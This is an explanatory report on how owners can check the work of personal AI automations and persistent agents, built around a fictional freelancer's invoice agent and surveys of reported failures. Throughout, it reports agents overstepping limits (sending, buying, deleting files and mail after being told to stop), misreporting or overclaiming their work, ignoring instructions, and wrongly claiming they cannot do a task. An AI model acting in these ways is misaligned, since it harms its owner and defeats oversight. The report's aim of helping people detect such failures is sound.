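# Checking the work of self-built AI automations and persistent personal agents

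## What personal automations and persistent agents are

A personal automation is a workflow that someone sets up for their own use. It runs on a schedule or when an event occurs, and an AI model does at least one of the steps. An agent is an AI model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools such as a mailbox, a folder of files or a web browser. Some agents are persistent, which means they keep their memory, access rights and pending tasks after a conversation ends, and they may act without a prompt. The owner of an automation or agent is the person who sets it up and on whose behalf it acts.

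Owners mostly hand over ordinary office and household work, such as mail, bookings, bills and spreadsheets. The difficult part is checking afterwards whether the tool did the work properly, which owners usually have to do without help.

The rest of this report uses a recurring fictional example, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A freelancer has an agent that reads new mail each working day, enters any invoices in a spreadsheet, drafts replies where they are due and archives the rest. In a month of 20 working days, it handles 1,000 messages, 60 of them with invoices, which averages 50 messages and three invoices a day.

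### One task, built three ways

Suppose the freelancer starts with an automation that handles only invoices. The trigger is the arrival of a message with an attachment. The workflow passes the attachment to a model with fixed instructions to return the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. The workflow, not the model, then writes those values into the next empty row. It has no memory, so it processes each message without any record of earlier ones. The report, if the freelancer asked for one, is a notification that a row has been added. The freelancer set the order of the steps in advance, which makes the automation predictable but inflexible. If a supplier sends a download link instead of an attachment, for example, the workflow doesn't start.

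With an agent, the freelancer types a request into a chat, such as "go through today's mail, enter the invoices, draft the replies, and archive the rest." The request both triggers the run and supplies its instructions. The software around the model gives it the request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call ("search the inbox for unread messages"), the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next call. If an invoice is behind a link, the model can use the browser to fetch it. This loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, and that message is the report. The steps aren't fixed beforehand, so two runs over the same inbox may differ. The agent won't process tomorrow's mail unless the freelancer asks again.

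The persistent agent uses the same loop, but a timer starts it. At eight on a working day, the software runs the model with its standing instructions, its notes from earlier runs (for example, that one client always sends a corrected invoice a day later) and the list of pending tasks. The model works through the mail, may stop to ask permission, adds to its notes and sends a report to the freelancer's phone. The freelancer may be away from the computer during the run. The running example uses this version.

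A persistent agent's continuity comes from its files, credentials and scheduled jobs, which a model reads afresh each time it runs, rather than from the model itself. Liu, Liu and Zhang, who have built an open-source rival to Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, read a copy of Muse's standing instructions for their paper *nanoMuse* (2026). According to that copy, about once an hour Meta replaces the virtual computer on which each person's agent runs. The home folder survives the replacement, and the agent's browser keeps its logins and open tabs from one task to the next.

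The timer, too, sits outside the model. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, a background program called the Gateway runs the timer. Schedules fire only while the Gateway is running, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, so a job set for eight won't run on time if the laptop is asleep, though the scheduler may catch up later. Setup also creates one job that the owner didn't explicitly request. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes this "Proactive check", which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day, to see whether anything needs attention.

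Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found the same division of labour when they read the code of twelve open-source agents and agent components, some meant as assistants and some as companions. Code starts the model, for instance when a timer goes off while the user is away, and the model decides what to do. They did not run the programs, so the finding describes design rather than behaviour. But it explains why owners can know exactly when their agent will start without knowing what it will do.

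### Report, trace and end state

After a run the freelancer can look at three different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

The report is the agent's account of what it did, and a model writes it the same way it writes any other text. On an average day it might read "3 invoices entered, 5 replies drafted, 42 messages archived".

The trace is a record, in order, of the agent's steps, its tool calls and their results. The surrounding software records the calls as they happen, so the trace doesn't depend on the model's summary of its own work. For the same morning, it would contain the inbox search, each message the agent opened, each attempt to write a row and the spreadsheet's response.

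The end state is the condition of the files, accounts and inboxes after the run. For example, it includes whether the spreadsheet has three new rows with the right amounts.

The report, the trace and the end state can disagree, and the freelancer's pay and tax depend only on the end state. The report might count three invoices when the trace contains only two attempts to write a row. Or the report and the trace might agree on three successful writes when all three went to last year's spreadsheet.

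Products increasingly show the owner some form of trace. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". Since the release described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes, OpenClaw's run history has recorded separately whether an automation ran, whether its result reached the owner and whether the whole request completed. The developers separated these because a job can run without error and still fail to deliver its message. Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, counts its timed runs, but the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* warns that the count "is not proof of a successful model response". None of these records compares the spreadsheet with the mail, so a run can look successful in all of them and still have entered a wrong amount.

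### What people use at the end of 2026

The oldest kind of tool is the workflow builder, such as Zapier. The owner uses menus to pick a trigger in one app and actions in others, and can put a model in between. Chat products now offer something similar. The help index for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* lists "Scheduled tasks" as the feature for automating one's work. OpenClaw's agent offers to automate a job after its owner has made much the same request several times. The agent restates the schedule and the task in plain words, waits for the owner to agree, and then immediately runs the job once so that the owner sees real output.

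Other people ask an AI model to write them a small script. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, its coding agent, to research, analyse, build and automate their work, up 400% from earlier in the year. It also said that Codex, first used by software developers, now serves a wider range of people. The 5 million figure covers every use of Codex, so it can't be used to tell how many people have a script running unattended. Some AI-written scripts call a model each time they run. Those that don't are ordinary programs, but an owner who can't read code still has to judge them by what they do, as they would judge an agent.

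Many owners are in that position. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions by adding memory files, timed wake-ups or tools to a general-purpose model. Six of the ten had no programming experience when they began. The interviews show that people can now assemble a persistent agent without being able to read its parts, though ten companion users from one social media platform can't represent owners in general.

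Self-hosted agents run on a computer or server that the owner controls, and the owner usually talks to them through an ordinary chat app. OpenClaw is the best known. Its own listing recorded 359,370 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 17 April 2026, but stars are bookmarks and measure interest rather than use. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described such agents as popular with developers but yet to catch on widely. New mail can start a run, which is the relevant feature for a task like the freelancer's. OpenClaw's August release added a mail watcher, off by default, which passes messages from approved senders to a restricted agent that can't send or change mail.

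Then, within a few weeks of September 2026, several companies released persistent agents for people who would never install a server. Liu and colleagues give these dates and locations:

| Agent | Maker | First released | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Nous Research | July 2025 | the owner's computer or server |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | November 2025 | the owner's computer or server |
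| Muse | Meta | 8 September 2026 | a virtual computer per person in Meta's cloud |
| Today | Today | 15 September 2026 | a cloud computer, with local apps |
| Manus Cue | Manus | 28 September 2026 | a cloud computer per agent |
| dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | a cloud computer per agent |

Muse is available in the United States, and Meta says it is free for most of what people need. It keeps working after its owner closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something. Owners choose which apps it connects to and whether it can only read email or also send it.

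OpenAI's dots are similar. Each has its own browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps the context between them. Owners can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect the work in an "Activity View". At launch, individuals needed the Pro plan and had to live outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, while business customers had wider access.

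Product names in this market change quickly. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's earlier tool for multi-step tasks, is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs readers to its successor, ChatGPT Work. Anyone who relied on the old tool for a weekly routine has had to move that routine to another tool.

### What is different when the owner is alone

In a sizeable company, different people write the invoice-processing software, test it and monitor it in daily use, and an accountant who had no part in building it reconciles the books at the end of the month. Each of them can catch what the others missed. A freelancer who builds their own invoice automation is responsible for all four jobs, but in practice probably only writes the software and does some of the testing.

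The makers test their products, but Meta can't test this freelancer's instructions on this freelancer's inbox, where one client writes amounts in the body of the message and another sends reminders that look like new invoices. Whether "archive the rest" is safe depends on what the remaining messages contain, which only the owner can know.

In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that as agents take over execution, users still have to put substantial effort into specifying the task, settling ambiguities and verifying the result. This is a position paper and does not measure that effort. But they favour persistent agents and want people to delegate more, which makes their acknowledgement of the remaining work somewhat more credible. They describe current products as moving from agents whose users steer each key decision towards agents that make routine decisions alone and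 stop at a few checkpoints.

The owner's absence makes this harder. In a chat, a person reads each answer as it arrives and can object immediately. A persistent agent may act on a real mailbox at eight in the morning, and the owner may not look at the results until that evening, or Friday, or when a client complains. Some people decide not to give agents such access at all. The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love the help but doesn't trust Muse or dots with mail or banking details, because outsiders could take advantage of the agents or the agents could "decide to go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". That is reasonable for a bank account, but many people will still give an agent access to an inbox full of invoices, and they then need some way to answer four questions.

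Users can't always tell whether an agent ran. A day without a message may mean that the agent had nothing to report, since OpenClaw's scheduled checks can end without a message by design, or it may mean that the computer was off. OpenClaw's developers enable new jobs by default to avoid this kind of uncertainty. They consider a job that visibly fails better than one that stays disabled, waiting for a confirmation that never comes, and never runs or shows the user why.

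One question is whether the automation did the whole task. The freelancer has 60 invoices for the month, and a spreadsheet that is missing three of them looks as finished as a complete one.

Checking the agent's work includes checking that it did only the task. It should have sent nothing, since its job is to draft, and it should have archived nothing that needed an answer. Even if the spreadsheet is perfect, the agent may have archived a client's urgent question.

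An automation that handles mail correctly in March may make mistakes by September, after a supplier has changed its invoice layout or the company behind the agent has switched to a new model. OpenAI's help index has an entry titled "What to expect when models change".

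## How they fail, and which failures their users notice

In autumn 2026 two research teams published catalogues of what goes wrong when people hand work to AI agents, one based on users' complaints on internet forums and the other on public records of AI incidents. Neither source can contain a failure that nobody noticed, so it helps to read the catalogues alongside studies that examined agents' runs directly.

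### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They were looking for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. Editing files outside the folder the user named would count, but an outage or an agent not being good enough at the task would not.

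The researchers built a first list of categories from 120 posts. They then had a language model search progressively larger samples for anything missing, which added six categories and brought the total to 23. Finally, a model labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Eight categories account for about three quarters of them:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
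|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before finishing | 4.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 10.3% means that about one in ten of the failures people described involved a false account of the agent's actions. They can't show how often agents fail or give false reports, because people seldom post about tasks that went well.

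Measuring how often agents fail requires giving them a fixed set of tasks and counting the results. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) did this with a set of errands. OpenClaw, in its default setup, completed 42% of them, and another agent, Fo, completed 71%. OpenClaw failed some errands because it lacked the necessary tools.

The forums also lean heavily towards programming, and about 74% of the posts that described a failure came from three forums devoted to coding tools. The researchers looked for forums on office and administrative uses, but those they found were mostly inactive and had fewer than 100 members. The labelling model missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample, though it was usually right about the ones it flagged.

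The largest category may rank first partly because its failures are so easy to notice. In one scenario that the team wrote from real posts, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app, returns after 20 minutes to a spinning icon, and hits the day's usage limit without getting a result. A persistent agent can waste money less visibly. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, from any subreddit, in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. One user discovered they were paying for "48 heartbeats a day to silently check if anything was scheduled", which matches OpenClaw's default schedule.

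Over the 18 months that Mittal and colleagues studied, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of complaints, while the share about running on too long, overspending or stopping early rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that models now follow instructions better, so people give them bigger jobs. They may be right, but the shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one raises the others even if nothing else gets worse.

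The study left out plain incompetence, so its list doesn't include errors such as misreading the amount on an invoice, which the freelancer would certainly care about. *WildClawBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, gives some idea of how common such errors are. It examined 300 OpenClaw runs across five models, and 169 of them failed, usually by producing wrong or incomplete output.

### What users remember, and what they miss

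In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents. Before showing any examples, the researchers asked each person to describe a time an agent had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories.

Each participant then read scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. This time, at least one person reported experiencing each category. How often people recalled a type of failure unaided had almost no relation to how often they recognised it from a scenario (the correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it unprompted. The Reddit ranking also had almost no relation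 to how often people had experienced each type of failure, with a correlation of 0.03.

An owner who lists things to check from memory will therefore probably leave some out, including failures that have already happened to them, so a prepared list is a better starting point.

Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for seriousness and for how easy it was to notice. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories, so participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Bypassing a security control and exposing private information scored highest for seriousness, at 4.24 and 4.14. Participants also rated taking a serious step without asking and misreporting completed work as both serious and hard to notice. An agent being wrong about its own tools, such as when it said it couldn't create a calendar event when it could, scored only 1.83 for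 seriousness.

The correlation may overstate the problem, because 178 of the 365 ratings came from people imagining a failure they hadn't experienced. People who only thought a failure plausible rated it 0.60 points more serious and 0.48 points harder to notice than people who had experienced it. Only five of 17 raters had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only one of 14 had seen one expose information. The scores for the gravest failures therefore came mostly from people imagining them, which would strengthen the correlation. But people can't report a failure they never noticed, so more of them may have experienced these failures than the counts show.

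Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and 77% of participants worked in software engineering or research. The survey also recorded people's opinions about noticing errors rather than planting errors and counting how many people found them.

The researchers asked what participants would change after each failure. New instructions to the agent were the most common longer-term remedy, at 36%. When an agent had overstepped, people tended to change its permissions by removing tools or making it ask first. When it had misreported its work or gamed a check, they tended to inspect the work themselves. People who had experienced a failure leaned towards new instructions and manual checks, while those imagining one were more likely to suggest changing permissions.

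Instructions are popular presumably because they take a minute to write. They are a weak remedy because ignored instructions make up 13.0% of the reported failures, and a new instruction doesn't help the owner check whether the agent followed it. One participant, whose agent had changed far more than it should have, threw the work away, redid the fix by hand, and now looks at the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant still rated the failure only "slightly serious", so the severity scores may not reflect how much work a failure causes.

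### Failures that give no sign

A silent failure is an error, omission or missed run with no visible sign, such as the three invoices missing from the freelancer's spreadsheet. Ma and colleagues found that OpenClaw users had a similar complaint, because an empty run could look the same as a finished one.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such failures. It describes an independent researcher's own assistant, a system built around OpenClaw with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks, which had stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents.

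One daily job never ran. Wu had written, tested and installed it, but nobody had added it to the schedule, and a job that doesn't start leaves no error message. In the longest incident, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backups and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which made it look as if nothing was wrong.

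In another type of failure, the model turns faulty input into convincing prose. In one case, the material for a nightly digest contained error messages where there should have been notes on industry news. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as an ordinary digest. Wu calls such behaviour "fail-plausible". Similarly, an expired mailbox login might lead the freelancer's agent to report "no new invoices today".

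A person discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something looked off, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis. That is encouraging for owners who can't write tests, but the figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner. The collection also excludes problems that the tests caught before they could become silent failures, and problems still hidden when the study ended. Wu and an AI model classified the incidents together, without an independent check.

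Agents often overlook their own mistakes too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and scientific tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake, the agent never noticed it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

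Feedback from outside the model made a large difference. Programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message led them to correct it. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong, but with less feedback to guide a fix, they solved only 19% of their tasks. Mail and spreadsheets probably provide even less feedback than a computer terminal, since a spreadsheet shows no error when a row is missing. Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved. In one, the agent freed up disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment. These were long technical jobs, so the percentages won't apply directly to handling a morning's mail.

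Sometimes the agent reasons sensibly from bad data, as it might if a mail search returned half the messages without an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns wrong data without any indication. Without protection, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases, and three leading models in 70.2%. When a warning accompanied the suspect data, the agents still tended to give a figure. A short instruction that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The freelancer could add such a line to the standing instructions, although this result applies to cases where something has already flagged the data as doubtful.

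### What changes when the agent does more alone

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 cases from two public databases that summarise reported AI incidents. The cases date from 2016 to 2026, and in each the trouble arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Agents here include chatbots and voice assistants. The study sorts the cases into 12 failure modes across three stages: while the agent is working, once something has gone wrong, and over long use.

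They also coded how much the agent did between points of human involvement. A person takes part at each step in a low-autonomy case, while in a high-autonomy case the agent leads and the person delegates, approves or observes. The freelancer's persistent agent is high-autonomy. An incident can involve several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
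|---|---|---|---|
| While working | Agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 91 |
| | User can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | User doesn't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 25 |
| | User can't easily pause or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| | User can't see what it is doing | 38 | 19 |
| Once wrong | Nobody notices before the error spreads | 152 | 38 |
| | No time to step in | 60 | 54 |
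| | Attempt to stop it or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No way to repair the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over long use | Behaviour moves away from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| | User becomes dependent on it | 54 | 5 |
| | Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. When a person takes part in every step, a failure is usually bad output, which the person can reject before it does damage. An agent that works alone has often acted before anyone checks. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to search, it would have returned a list, even with the same misunderstanding.

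It also becomes harder to see what the agent is doing. A user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. Stopping an agent can be difficult even for someone who is watching. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Meta employee's email after she had told it to stop.

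The third change happens over time, as an agent carries its memory and permissions from one task to the next. The freelancer might give the agent access to a client's shared folder in February to collect a single invoice, and never revoke that access. The permission is sensible at the time, but by November the project is over and the agent can still read the folder.

Wang and colleagues conclude that failures depend on the setup as well as the model, and that the same model can fail differently on the same task in a different setup. This is useful to owners, who can't retrain a model but can decide how much it does between checks. But the evidence comes from comparing cases, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so some of the apparent effect of autonomy may be a difference between old and new products. Public records also over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories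 in English. A missing invoice is unlikely to reach the news, and the 152 cases of unnoticed errors include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

### A working list

Together, the two catalogues give an owner a list of failures to look for under each of the four questions. Neither has a category for a run that never started, so that entry comes from Wu's incidents. The entry for a wrong result comes from *WildClawBench*. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own trace shows it didn't do. Drift is a gradual change in what an automation does even though its owner changed nothing.

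| Question | Failure | In the freelancer's case | What the freelancer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it run? | Missed run | The computer is off at eight and the agent reads no mail | Nothing, as on a quiet day |
| | Idle running | The agent reopens one message until it hits its usage limit | No new rows, and perhaps a larger bill |
| Did it do the whole task? | Early stop | It enters two of three invoices | A tidy spreadsheet |
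| | Wrong result | It enters 1,540 as 1,450 | An ordinary row |
| | Overclaim | It writes two rows and reports three | "3 invoices entered" |
| Did it do only the task? | Overstepping | It sends a reply that it should only have drafted | Perhaps nothing until the client answers |
| | Ignored instruction | It archives a client's question despite a rule against doing so | A pleasingly empty inbox |
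| Does it still work? | Drift | Its sorting slowly changes, and it archives more reminders unread | Reports much like last month's |
| | Outdated permission | It can still read the folder of a former client | Nothing |

Idle running is the easiest of these to spot, because the expected rows don't appear and the cost may rise. To spot most of the others, the freelancer would have to check something besides the agent's report, such as the original mail or the list of permissions.

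A change in the agent's surroundings can also make a working routine harmful. In another scenario from Mittal and colleagues, an agent handles customer refunds correctly until a routine security update changes the key it uses to reach the payment system. The agent then starts writing refund records directly into the database. The records look complete, but no customer receives any money, and the problem lasts until a routine audit finds it.

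Checking for every failure on the list every day would take up much of the time the agent saves, and users already resent the work of supervision. Ma and colleagues coded posts by whether the writers described getting what mattered to them. Writers did so in 67.7% of the posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 29.4% of those about the effort of watching and checking it. Repeated failures rarely made people give up their agent. Instead, they tried another model, moved the agent to another computer or gave it less ambitious work.

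## Deciding how much checking a task deserves

Most messages the freelancer's agent handles matter very little, but a few matter a great deal. Deciding how much checking each kind of action deserves is easier than deciding how far to trust the agent as a whole.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should cover everything the agent can do, which is usually more than its owner asked it to do. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. A list based on his request would have contained only "search for tables", so the freelancer should base the list on what the agent can access. An agent that can archive mail can often delete it too, and one with a logged-in browser may be able to place orders.

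Each action then gets five ratings. The figures below are invented and based on a rate of $60 an hour for the freelancer's time, so a one-minute check costs $1.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Chance of error | Would the owner notice anyway? | Can the owner undo it? | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice | $200 | 2% | Perhaps, if a supplier complains | Yes, until the money or tax return has gone | $1 |
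| Draft a reply | $40 | 5% | Not if they send it unread | Yes, until they send it | 50 cents |
| Archive a message | $5 | 2% | Only if the sender writes again | Yes, but the answer may be late | 25 cents |
| Send a message, which is outside the task | Up to the loss of a client | Unknown | When somebody replies | No | 50 cents, if the agent waits |

A special check adds little if the owner would spot the error within the hour anyway. An error that stays hidden can keep doing damage, and many stay hidden. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light.

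Whether an action can be undone affects when to check it, as well as how much could be lost. The freelancer can wait until Friday to look through archived messages, but has to read an email before it goes out.

### When a check pays

Call the chance of error *p*, the chance that the check catches it *d*, the loss avoided by catching it *L* and the cost of the check *c*. Without a check, an item costs the owner *p × L* on average. With one, the owner pays *c* every time and still bears the errors that slip through, which comes to *c + p × (1 − d) × L*. The second figure is lower when

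*p × d × L > c*

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors in invoice entries. Each check then avoids an average loss of 0.02 × 0.90 × $200, or $3.60, and takes $1 worth of time. Over a month's 60 invoices, the freelancer spends $60 worth of time and avoids about $216 in losses, so checking every entry makes sense.

For an archived message, the same calculation gives 0.02 × 0.90 × $5, or 9 cents, against a 25-cent check. Checking all 840 messages archived in a month would cost $210 and avoid about $76 in losses. The freelancer should check a sample instead. Catching the few errors in the sample will save less than the checks cost, but the sample can show whether the error rate has risen. At these prices, checking every message would become worthwhile if more than about 5.6% of them were wrong.

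The $5 is an average, though, across newsletters that nobody will miss and questions from clients. With the same error rate, a 25-cent check pays whenever a mistake would lose more than about $14. The freelancer can therefore check every message from current clients and sample the rest.

### Where the rule misleads

Owners seldom know *p* when they start. Testing can provide an estimate, and a rough one is often enough, because the owner only needs to know whether *p* is above the error rate at which a check breaks even. That rate is *c* divided by *d × L*, which for invoices is about 0.56%, or one error in 180. The freelancer should check every invoice whether the agent gets 1% or 4% of them wrong, because both rates are above 0.56%.

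Averages are a poor guide to rare, large losses. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of costing $20,000, and a $2 check would catch the error nine times in ten. The check avoids an average loss of $1.80, so under the rule it isn't worth doing. A large company that takes the same risk a million times can plan around that average. But a freelancer with $5,000 in savings couldn't cover even one such loss, and should either do that action themselves or cap the amount the agent can spend.

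The formula also treats errors as separate events, but one misunderstanding may affect many items. For example, a supplier might change its invoice layout, causing the agent to enter the pre-tax amount for all ten of that supplier's invoices. If there is a 2% chance of this, checking the first invoice before the others arrive avoids an average loss of $36, ten times the earlier figure. Heavier checking is worthwhile after any change to the layout, the instructions or the model.

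An owner can easily leave other people's losses out of *L*. If the agent sends one client's figures to another, the freelancer may lose nothing, while the first client suffers a harm they never agreed to risk. Vogel points out that a mistaken purchase may be refundable but an intimate disclosure can't be taken back. An owner can add a client's loss to their own if it can be measured in money. If it can't, I would not expect a more careful calculation to help, and the agent shouldn't be able to make the disclosure.

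### Why some results are cheap to check

Verifying an answer can take far less work than finding it. Solving an equation may take an hour, but substituting the answer back in takes a minute. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook uses the term "certificate" for something that lets a person verify a calculation with much less effort than it took to find the solution. Many errands have a rough equivalent. An agent may search dozens of flights to find one that leaves after noon, allows a suitcase and costs under $300, and the agent's owner can confirm all three conditions from the booking page. But to confirm that it was the cheapest such flight, the owner would have to repeat the search.

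Likewise, comparing a row with its invoice takes a minute, but making sure no invoice is missing means going back through the mail or finding an independent total, such as a supplier's statement. Cook also recommends consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. These take little effort, but passing one doesn't prove the work correct, since two wrong amounts can cancel out.

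Archiving has no such shortcut, because the freelancer has to read a message to judge whether it needed an answer, and reading is most of the work they handed over. Long documents are even harder to check. In Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a specialist in modernising old software describes an agent that took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words about one program. The customer's experts scanned the first 10 to 20 lines and thought it looked good, but reading it thoroughly would have taken hours. The specialist argues that the parts that are easy to verify are usually also easy for the model to get right, so a correct opening is weak evidence that the rest is correct.

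A skim has a low *c* and a low *d*. Suppose the freelancer skims each invoice row for 25 cents and catches 10% of the errors. The skim avoids an average loss of 40 cents per row, so it passes the rule with a net gain of 15 cents, but the full check has a net gain of $2.60. When several checks are possible, the owner should pick the one for which *p × d × L* exceeds *c* by the most.

Owners can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check. The Microsoft specialist recommends giving experts the list of business rules that the agent extracted, rather than the whole document, and having them confirm or correct each rule. The freelancer could have the agent put a link to the original message beside every row, which might cut the check from a minute to 20 seconds.

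### When checking costs more than the work

Checking may take longer than doing the task by hand. The experts in the Microsoft anecdote asked whether they were expected to read everything, and users of personal agents also resent having to supervise them. But we can't tell from complaints and anecdotes how often supervision uses up the time saved, because they don't include measurements of the hours spent.

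An owner can do this calculation for their own tasks. Say an invoice takes three minutes to enter by hand, which costs $3. With the agent, the freelancer pays $1 for the check, an average of 40 cents for errors it misses and about 5 cents to fix the ones it catches. That saves $1.55 an invoice, or $93 a month, before subtracting the agent's subscription and setup time. If the check also took three minutes, entering the invoices by hand would cost less.

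A fair comparison also counts the mistakes people make. If the freelancer mistypes 1% of invoices and never notices, working by hand costs $5 an invoice once those errors are included.

The objection holds for archiving if the freelancer checks every message. Checking the agent's decision takes about 15 seconds, the same as reading and archiving the message by hand, so a full check leaves no saving. Without checks, errors cost an average of 10 cents per message, compared with 25 cents to handle each one by hand. If the freelancer can accept some mistakes, delegation still saves $126 a month, minus the cost of checking a sample. When a summary has to be complete and correct, and checking it means reading all the sources, the owner may as well write it.

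### Who bears the loss

*L* depends partly on whether anyone will refund the owner. Owners can sometimes get refunds for purchases, but at the end of 2026 the rules are unsettled and mostly treat an agent's purchase as its owner's.

US rules protect consumers against unauthorised payments. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute software to merchants, explains why that protection may not cover payments made by an AI agent. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is unauthorised only if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it. An owner who gives an agent a card has arguably given it authority, but regulators haven't yet applied either definition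 to AI agents.

Under Visa's October 2026 rules, cardholders are responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves, according to Chargeflow. The rules don't include a separate procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget but books the wrong flight. The card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. Neither major card network has a public dispute code for an agent that misread its instructions.

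American Express has promised to cover such errors. Its executive Luke Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the customer and the merchant when a registered agent was at fault. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US cards and to agents that have sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. Customers must first try to return the item where possible, and the company may refuse claims based on subjective requests such as "best". That page describes the protection as coming "in the future", but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* listed it in November as already available, so cardholders should confirm that it applies before relying on it.

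Approving each purchase helps establish what the owner agreed to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool that requires a security check for each purchase and keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes. Chargeflow adds that the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen, and that OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. An owner who approves the wrong item without reading those details will therefore have a weak case in a dispute.

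Without such a record, a dispute can be hard to resolve even if everyone is honest. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Owners should keep a copy of what they asked for.

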